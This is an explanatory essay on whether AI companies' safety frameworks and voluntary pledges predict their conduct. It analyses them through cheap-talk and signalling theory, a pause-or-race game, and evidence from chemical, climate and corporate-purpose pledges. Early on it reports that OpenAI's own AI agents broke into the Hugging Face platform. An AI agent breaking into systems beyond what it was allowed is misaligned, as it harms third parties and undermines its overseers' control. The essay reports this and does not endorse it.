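# Do AI companies' public statements about risk predict how they will behave?

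## What AI companies say about risk and what it means for a statement to be reliable

In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reaffirmed a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy containing that commitment in February 2026. In the current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot follow its own recommendations for industry-wide safety "unilaterally", meaning regardless of what its rivals do.

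Companies that build the most capable AI systems often talk about the dangers. They publish policies on dangerous capabilities and sign pledges with governments, and their executives warn of catastrophe. Regulators, investors, customers and journalists see little of what happens inside these companies, so they rely on such statements to guess what a company will do when safety requires time or money. How much they should rely on a statement depends first on what kind of statement it is.

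### Five kinds of statement

A risk warning is a public statement that AI, or a company's own work on it, could cause serious harm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, issued one on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company wrote that two recent developments had highlighted the growing risks of more capable systems. In July, its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the highest danger level for hacking in OpenAI's own policy. A warning like this does not by itself commit the company to any action, though a reader may infer that it will slow down.

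A conditional commitment has the form "if X happens, we will stop". For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches it if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI commits to halting further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This clause requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards before resuming, but a separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

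Unconditional commitments apply whether or not any particular event occurs. For example, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months, and to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. Outsiders can see whether the reports are published on schedule, but they need someone inside the company to tell them whether the unredacted version was shared.

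Other statements describe current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments in which its models use tools. Such a description can be false when it is published, but it doesn't commit the company to continuing the practice. If OpenAI switched the monitoring off in January, the November statement would still have been true. Anthropic partly addresses this for its Risk Reports by promising either to keep its practice in line with what a report describes or to disclose noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report.

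Forecasts are the easiest statements to mistake for promises. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way, but in late October Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 definition of Critical. The forecast therefore seems to have failed, but OpenAI broke no promise, because it had written "we expect" and not "we will".

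Companies mix these kinds of statements, sometimes within a paragraph. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments" but says it will publicly grade itself against, which puts the roadmap somewhere between a forecast and a promise. When a company is said in a headline to have "pledged" something, the verb in its original statement can show whether it made a promise.

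### The pledges and the frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight voluntary commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, with outside experts taking part. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four promises were to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, to report publicly on each significant new model, to research risks to society, and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

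Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023. The companies intended to follow the commitments only until regulation covered much the same issues. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the White House changed the scope for the September group, so that models were measured against each company's own most advanced model. They also found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor compliance. On the day the commitments were announced, Fortune (2023) reported that they did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

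The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced a more demanding set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed, including the large American developers and others from China, the United Arab Emirates and France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, committed each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In the framework, the signatory was to set its own thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. On outside scrutiny, they promised only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others help assess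 their models and their adherence to their frameworks.

A safety framework is a company's published policy that lists dangerous capability levels and the safeguards required at each. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks. Three of these have drawn the most attention.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the oldest of these policies and has gone through nine versions. Its thresholds range from models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and has committed only to the plans.

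OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the lower capability level, "High", needs security controls during development and safeguards before release. A model that reaches the higher level, "Critical", needs the full safeguards during development.

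The third is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in its fourth version since May 2024. The company uses "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and in April 2026 it added lower "Tracked" levels for some of these risks.

| Document | Who wrote it | Who can change it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
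| White House commitments | The White House, with the companies' agreement | No stated procedure | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments (AGORA) | The two host governments announced the text; the signatories agreed to it | Each signatory may let its approach "evolve" if it gives public reasons | Each signatory reports on itself |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees | An outside reviewer about once a year, on procedure only; outside review of Risk Reports in some cases |
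| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A board committee; outside testers where OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies; outsiders "where required or appropriate" |

Under all three frameworks, each company can change its own promises and no outsider can veto the change, but the internal checks differ. Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval. OpenAI's chief executive can follow or reject the advisory group's recommendation, and the company states that the group cannot "filibuster", though the board may reverse a decision.

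Laws have begun to require some of the safety practices that AI companies describe in public. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It added that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements, and for those the main assurance is still the company's word.

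### Belief and conduct

A company's statement about risk is reliable to the extent that the company goes on to do what the statement gives a reasonable listener grounds to expect. This is separate from whether the speaker believes the statement, though people who argue over whether to trust an AI company often confuse the two. If the statement is a commitment, its text specifies what the company should do. Warnings don't promise any particular action, so the test for them has to be looser, something like whether companies that warn of a danger then take more care over it than they otherwise would.

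A company's statement about risk can be sincere but a poor guide to its behaviour, or the reverse. Anthropic justified its change of policy by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Someone who made the earlier commitment sincerely could still find that argument convincing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, observes that the new policy's Risk Reports give Anthropic a way to signal that it views risk across the industry as unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. A reader who took such a signal to mean that a halt was imminent could therefore be wrong even though the signal was honest.

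Less attention goes to the reverse case, in which a company regards a pledge as public relations but keeps it because it has no reason not to. Within days of the announcement of the White House commitments, the law firm Slaughter and May reported the objection that the companies would red-team their models before release anyway. An outsider can predict conduct very well from a promise like that but learns almost nothing new from it. A promise is informative if the company would have some reason to drop it. Wang and colleagues ask for disclosures that would show whether companies changed their behaviour relative to what they would have done without the commitments, which seems the right request.

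Sincerity is also harder to observe than conduct, which at least leaves evidence. Sincerity depends on a person's state of mind, and a company of several thousand people doesn't have a single one.

### How a statement can fail

The clearest failure is a breach, where a company violates a commitment that is still in force. Even a breach can be hard to establish. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. This looks like a breach, but whether it was one or only a delay depends on which models the developers had agreed to open to testing and by when.

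When a company revises a commitment, conduct that would have violated the old text may no longer violate the new one. OpenAI had once said that it would release no model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but it replaced that rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The new rule lets OpenAI release a model at the High level once it judges the safeguards sufficient, so some releases that would have broken the old rule in March were allowed in May. The Seoul commitments also let signatories change their approaches if they publish their reasons, so a company that drops a pause commitment and explains why can argue that it has kept its word.

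This makes a company's record hard to score. Counting only breaches would make every company look too good, because any of them can amend an inconvenient rule before it applies. But counting every revision as a failure would be unfair, because some revisions tighten the rules. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic amended its policy to let its trust demand outside review of a Risk Report. The direction and timing of a change matter, above all whether the company loosened a rule just as the rule was about to constrain it. Anthropic accepts a version of this test for its roadmap, saying it will strive not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, accuses four companies of "moving the goalposts" on their pause commitments.

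Some wording is too vague to test. Google DeepMind will deploy a model that has reached a misuse threshold if it assesses that the remaining risk is at "an acceptable level", and if the model's weights have either the recommended security or security that the company otherwise considers adequate. It is hard to imagine conduct that would clearly violate this, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. OpenAI's framework has a similar problem. In October 2026, as Help Net Security reported, the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for Astra. The framework permits this if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but OpenAI decides whether they do, and there is no published number that an outsider could cite to dispute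 its decision.

Last, the condition in a conditional commitment may never arise. Anthropic still promises to delay development in one important case, when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It will then hold back as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether this scenario applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that is only a statement of intent. If the race stays close, the condition will never hold and nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have stopped. Even a long list of such untested promises is poor evidence of good or bad faith, because they have been neither kept nor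 broken. OpenAI's condition for Critical cyber capability also went unmet for more than sixteen months, until Astra met it.

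## Why a sincere statement can still fail to predict conduct

Until an event tests a commitment, outsiders can judge it only by the company's words. Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from words alone, usually by imagining a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and who cares what the listener does next. An AI company talking to a regulator fits this description well. It knows how capable its unreleased models are, and it has at least some idea what it would do if one turned out to be dangerous.

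### Talk that costs nothing

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define their subject as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". They argue that such messages can be informative, contrary to the common view, because a misled listener makes mistakes that can hurt the speaker. In their first example, Sally tells an employer whether her ability is high or low, and the employer gives her either a demanding job or an easy one. If a high-ability Sally would be bored in the easy job and a low-ability Sally would be overwhelmed in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. They then suppose that Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. A low-ability Sally would now claim high ability too, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

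AI companies want some of their statements to be believed only if they are true, and others to be believed either way. Suppose a company warns a cybersecurity agency that its model has found a flaw in software the company runs. It wants the agency to believe this only if the flaw is real. But it would like regulators to think its safeguards are adequate whether or not they are, so a bare assurance about them is weak evidence even when it is true.

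Most cases lie between these. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in such cases the speaker reports only a broad range containing the truth, and the listener does better as the two parties' interests get closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model's danger runs from 0 to 10 and the regulator starts out thinking every value equally likely. The company also wants to avoid a disaster, but would like the regulator to believe a figure one point below the truth. Precise reports can't work, because the company would always subtract a point and the regulator would always add it back. The company can instead say "low" for anything up to 7 and "high" above that. The regulator then assumes 3.5 or 8.5, the averages of the two ranges. A company whose model is at 9 would like the regulator to believe 8, and 8.5 is much closer to that than 3.5, so it truthfully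 says "high". If the company wanted to understate the danger by three points, it would say "low" every time and the word would mean nothing.

Some of the vague wording in safety frameworks may have a fairly innocent explanation. When a company has a moderate incentive to shade the truth, people may believe what it says about broad levels of risk, even though nobody would believe it if it gave an exact probability.

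### How far a commitment should move a listener

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all AI companies would pause if their safeguards proved inadequate, and half would not. Both kinds of company find it useful to commit to pausing, so 90% of those that would pause make the commitment, and so do 70% of the rest. Out of 100 companies, that is 45 of the 50 that would pause and 35 of the 50 that wouldn't. A listener who hears a company make the commitment should therefore raise their estimate of the probability that it would pause from 50% to 56% (45 out of 80).

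The listener gets the new odds by multiplying the original odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is from a company that will act on it than from one that will not. Here the ratio is 90 divided by 70, or about 1.3.

In this example, silence is more informative than a commitment. Only 5 of the 20 companies that make no commitment would stop, so silence should lower a listener's estimate of the chance that a company would stop from 50% to 25%. When nearly every company signs a pledge, signing is weak evidence of good intentions, but refusing can be fairly strong evidence against them.

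If the commitment were burdensome enough for companies that don't mean it that only 20% of them made it, 10 of them would join the 45 honest companies. Belief that a company making the commitment is honest would then rise to 45 out of 55, or 82%, and the likelihood ratio would be 4.5. A burden that put off half the companies of each kind wouldn't help, because the ratio would stay at 1.3 and belief would still rise only to 56%.

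MIT IDE's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring* describes an easily sent signal that stopped being informative in this way. Freelance platforms let workers say how many hours a week they were available, and at first employers could use the answers. Eventually 88.6% of workers said they were available for 30 hours or more, however busy they were, and those workers accepted invitations barely more often than the others.

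### Four ways to make a statement expensive

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why a signal has to be more costly for senders who lack the quality it is meant to show. In its example, an employer can't tell which applicants are worth a wage of 2 and which are worth 1, so it pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs the weaker applicants 1 and the stronger ones a half. If the employer requires between one and two units, only the stronger applicants gain by getting the education, so it separates the two groups. If the employer requires only half a unit, everyone gets it and the employer still can't tell them apart. The same should hold for AI companies. Giving an outsider the power to halt training would be a small sacrifice for a company that would halt anyway and a large one for a company that wouldn't.

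*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished two ways a government might make a threat believable by accepting or risking a loss, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

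A tied-hands commitment harms the company only if the company breaks it. CSET puts public commitments to test AI models in this group, and OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level also fits. If OpenAI continued anyway, its staff, its customers and the press could point to the promise, but the damage would depend on whether they noticed and cared. OpenAI could also avoid most of the damage by changing the promise first.

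A company cannot recover sunk costs, whatever it does next. CSET gives the example of large investments in testing facilities. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safeguards) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic could not get that effort back, but this is only modest evidence of caution, since almost any developer would want to know what its best model could do.

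Instalment costs fall due later, whether or not anyone challenges the company. CSET's examples include tools that account for the chips in data centres and continuing verification of AI systems. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to selected partners also carried an instalment cost, because the company gave up wider sales for as long as the limits lasted. Quek points out that instalment costs have a weakness sunk costs don't, because the sender may stop incurring them. Anthropic could have opened Mythos to everyone at any time, so each further month of restraint was stronger evidence than the announcement.

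A company's restraint is also weaker evidence of its own caution when someone else asked for it. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026, reportedly at the request of the US government, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Finally, a company pays reducible costs in advance but recovers some of them if it keeps its word. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. CSET's examples include investment in interpretable models. OpenAI built protections for Astra and later reused them for GPT-6.1 Terra, so the early spending made it cheaper to keep a promise to apply safeguards, but it didn't make a promise to stop more credible.

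Quek tested the four forms on 1,707 American adults. Each read that one country had threatened another with war over territory. The country had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, where 10 was extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

| Form of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
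| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

People found a low-cost signal no more convincing than a costless one, except when the signal used reducible costs. With instalments, even the highest cost had no statistically clear advantage over a costless threat. But people were judging imaginary countries, and their judgments measure what listeners believe, which may differ from what they ought to believe. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with costly signals, but he calls it a puzzle that this logic doesn't hold in every real case.

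CSET's case study of how companies release language models includes OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude. CSET cautions that firms may think about costs differently from governments and that not all signals are intentional. The first point seems to me harder for an outsider to deal with, because a month's delay might cost one company a great deal but cost nothing to another whose product wasn't ready.

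### A race between two companies

Even a company that means what it says may later have incentives to act differently. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause or race. The payoffs include everything the companies care about, including safety, with Company A's listed first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the chief executives of companies A and B both promise to pause, and both sincerely prefer both companies pausing to both racing. When the time comes to decide, if A expects B to pause, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing.

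The example needs only a weaker sort of sincerity, in which an executive wants the joint pause and expects to take part in it. A more sincere executive might pause anyway, but then the table has the wrong numbers for that company, because keeping its word must be worth more to it than the point it gives up. Farrell and Rabin also note that in experiments with moderate stakes, people often behave as if they want to cooperate provided the other player does, but the stakes in AI are unlikely to feel moderate to the people making the decision.

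The result changes if the lone racer's payoff is 2 instead of 4. If A expects B to pause, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it pauses. If A expects B to race, A still gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it races. Both companies pausing and both racing are now stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing. A therefore does better by pausing when *p* is more than one half.

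A promise can therefore influence conduct in the second game in a way it couldn't in the first. Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-committing" if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. A promise to pause passes that test when racing alone yields 2. But it fails another of their tests. A company that secretly planned to race would get 2 if its rival paused and 1 if its rival raced, so it would make the same promise. The economist Robert Aumann argued that this makes such promises unbelievable. Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

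The lone racer's payoff could fall if a government fined it, if customers left, or if the rival noticed quickly and started racing again, cutting short the advantage. This last possibility explains why companies that make promises conditional on their rivals tend to ask for verification. The software firm NineTwoThree reports on its blog that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a slowdown in which it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. In the first game, racing has the highest payoff when the rival pauses, so without verification even a conditional promise would be hard to keep.

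Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both race indefinitely without breaking their word, because neither has promised to pause first. A conditional promise is a reason to expect restraint only if something else, such as a treaty or an inspection scheme, is likely to bring about the first pause.

Anthropic's current promise to delay if it has a significant lead concerns a different number in the table, the 0 that a company gets if it pauses alone. A company far ahead of its rivals can pause for a while without losing everything, because the rivals need time to catch up. Once the lead is gone, a company that pauses alone stands to lose a lot, and the promise no longer applies.

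### Promises that outlast their reasons

A promise can fail even without pressure from a rival. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a government that doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, and so would like to announce that it will never build flood defences there. But people can see that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government then builds the defences. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best plan to follow when the time comes.

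*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Nobel committee's background paper, stresses that, surprisingly, a government can abandon a policy it announced even when its aims don't conflict with its citizens' and no unforeseen shock occurs. The government's aims stay the same, but once people have acted on their expectations, keeping its word can no longer influence those actions.

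A company can also sincerely commit to a pause and later decide against it. When it makes the commitment, it may want cautious researchers to join and legislators to hold off on regulation. By the time a model crosses the threshold for pausing, the researchers have joined, the legislators have either held off or acted, and a pause would bring mostly disadvantages. The company can weigh these considerations honestly both times and reach different conclusions.

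Spence remarks, however, that someone who expects to return to a market repeatedly has a reason to report accurately now, so that people will believe them later. This concern for reputation should help hold an AI company to its word, since it will want regulators and recruits to trust it next year too. It will help less if the company comes to think that the next model will decide who wins the race.

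Whether a costly signal predicts conduct also depends on the kind of signal. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them. A sunk cost can show what a company wanted when it paid, but it doesn't change what the company will want in two years. A company can change its later incentives by tying its hands, which means arranging to be penalized if it backs out, as long as it can't cancel the penalty.

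The people who make a sincere commitment may also leave, and the successors who inherit it may never have found the argument for it convincing. The Nobel committee's paper describes policy as a game in which present and future policymakers are separate players, and at a company they may literally be different people. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it considered its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, and it released the model in stages over the rest of that year. According to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a newsletter article, Jack Clark's policy team made that decision and Clark argued for it in public, while Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model. Clark co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Amodei now runs it. Anyone who used OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 to predict its conduct in 2022 was partly relying on the judgment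 of people who had left for a competitor.

### Does an admission of danger deserve extra weight?

People often give more weight to a statement against interest, which is one that harms the speaker's own position. An AI company that says its product could cause a catastrophe may frighten customers and invite regulation. A company that thought its product was harmless would have little reason to take that risk, so the warning looks like good evidence that the company believes it.

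A warning about risk can also help the company that makes it. A model that could bring down a power grid must be very powerful, so investors may want a share of it. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work where the management worries too. A company may also welcome strict rules if it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals can't. TechTrenches compares OpenAI's claim about GPT-2 with Anthropic's 2026 claim that Mythos could find thousands of unpatched flaws across every major operating system and browser. Both claims warned of danger while also making the models look impressive.

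Farrell and Rabin suggest that a listener start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" When a company issues a general warning about AI, that question has too many plausible answers for the listener to give the warning much extra weight. The warning may still be sincere, but a company that didn't believe it might have said the same thing.

The regulatory risk of warning about AI may also be smaller than it looks. In June 2026 an executive order asked AI companies to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The original period was 90 days, and the government reportedly shortened it after lobbying, according to Chatham House. If companies expect they can soften the rules that follow their warnings, they risk less by warning.

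Some admissions are much less attractive to investors. A company that discloses that its safeguards failed, that its staff ignored a test result or that it broke one of its own rules exposes itself to lawsuits and gains little prestige. I would give such a disclosure more weight, particularly if no one else was about to reveal the problem. I would still be somewhat cautious, because a company that expects a leak may confess first to control how the story comes out.

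Even a credible warning may not predict restraint. In the first version of the race above, both companies could know exactly how dangerous racing was, say so publicly, and still race. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public was better evidence of what it would do with the model than its description of what the model could do.

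## How voluntary pledges have fared in other industries

Few AI safety commitments have faced a hard test, but companies in other industries have made voluntary pledges for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. A pledge can predict a company's behavior because it changes that behavior, or because it attracts companies that would have behaved well or badly anyway. A regulator deciding whether pledges can replace rules needs to know whether they change behavior, but an outsider who only wants to predict behavior can also learn from which companies sign.

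### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures, but each company decided how much pollution to cut. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

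King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked using the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and line of business. The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than others in their sector. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

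Heavy polluters were more likely to join, so anyone who took membership as a sign of a clean company would have been misled. In the previous section's terms, the likelihood ratio was below 1. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between facilities, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explain that this test relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. They also distrust the figures King and Lenox used to estimate output, because factories could report them on different scales. A factory whose production had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio of that year's output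 to the previous year's as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining. Pressure to clean up a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead Dow to join, but it wouldn't directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Using pressures of this kind, they too found that members' plants did not cut pollution more than non-members' comparable plants. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants polluted more.

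The same programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that participation prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, matching members' plants with similar ones, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

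A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while its pollution mostly harms its neighbours. An accident also hurts other chemical companies. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had a self-regulatory body. The body's members therefore had some reason to care about each other's safety.

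### Targets that vanished before they fell due

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines what happened at 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their carbon emissions by 2020. It uses the companies' own reports to CDP, which collects climate disclosures from businesses, and includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

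| Outcome by 2021 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that they had met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported a result short of the target | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on the target without having met it | 320 | 30.7% |

*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the airline's climate goal for that year. Finnair had set two new goals, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

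A company that drops a target hasn't necessarily failed. Some of the 320 that did so adopted more ambitious targets, and as a group the 320 cut emissions about as much as the companies that reported success. But where Jiang and colleagues could determine the result from disclosed emissions, 63% of the companies would have missed their targets. If that share held for all 320, about 200 of them missed. Adding the companies that reported failure brings the total to about 290, more than three times the number reported. Counting only the reported failures would make corporate promises look far more reliable than they were.

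Companies benefited from announcing targets and generally weren't penalised for missing them. After an announcement, press coverage of the company's environmental record became more favourable and rating agencies raised its environmental scores. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in favourable coverage, environmental scores or share price after a company missed its target. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. In the days around the articles, shares in Kraft Heinz fell by 5.8% and those in FedEx by 4.2%, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a company may do better to say nothing about a missed target than to admit missing it.

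Companies in health care, finance, property and information technology, which emit relatively little carbon, met their emissions targets most often. Materials and energy companies met theirs least often, and about 39% of energy companies' targets disappeared. Companies seem to have kept their promises more often when doing so required less change to their main business. In this respect, an AI company's promise to publish a report is like a bank's emissions target, while a promise to stop training its best model is more like an oil company's.

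Companies that received more coverage of their emissions met more of their targets and dropped fewer. Where environmental disclosure was mandatory, however, more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it better to drop a target than to miss it, though they add that companies elsewhere may be reporting lower-quality successes.

### Checking public words against company records

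Some pledges set no specific target. In August 2019 the chief executives of many large American companies signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, that committed them to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as to shareholders. Two years later, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) concluded in *‘Stakeholder’ Talk Proves Empty Again* that companies still put shareholders first. According to Fortune (2021), they reasoned that a real change of purpose would have appeared in several important corporate documents.

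However, a company might treat its workers better without rewriting any documents. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) looked at conduct and reached a more favourable view. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia. They also had better environmental and social ratings, both when they signed and later.

These findings are compatible, because the statement may have attracted companies that already behaved somewhat better. In that case, it helped outsiders predict conduct without changing it. The ratings are weak evidence of better behavior, though, because rating agencies also raised companies' scores for announcing climate targets that some later missed. The withdrawals from Russia are better evidence because they are actions, but the effect was small.

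ExxonMobil's record on climate change concerns the company's knowledge and public statements rather than a pledge. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared every available warming projection the company's scientists documented between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Most were accurate, and they were at least as good as projections from independent academic and government models. In a release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran said that in public the company exaggerated the uncertainties and feigned ignorance about when human-caused warming would be measurable. ExxonMobil has said such accusations are false.

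The case shows that a company's public doubts about a danger can be a very poor guide to its own scientists' findings. It does not show how common such conduct is, because researchers studied ExxonMobil after damaging documents had come to light. Outsiders also could not have compared the company's statements with its research when doing so would have been most useful. Supran and colleagues note that journalists discovered the internal memos in 2015, more than three decades after the earliest projections.

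### What the more successful programmes had

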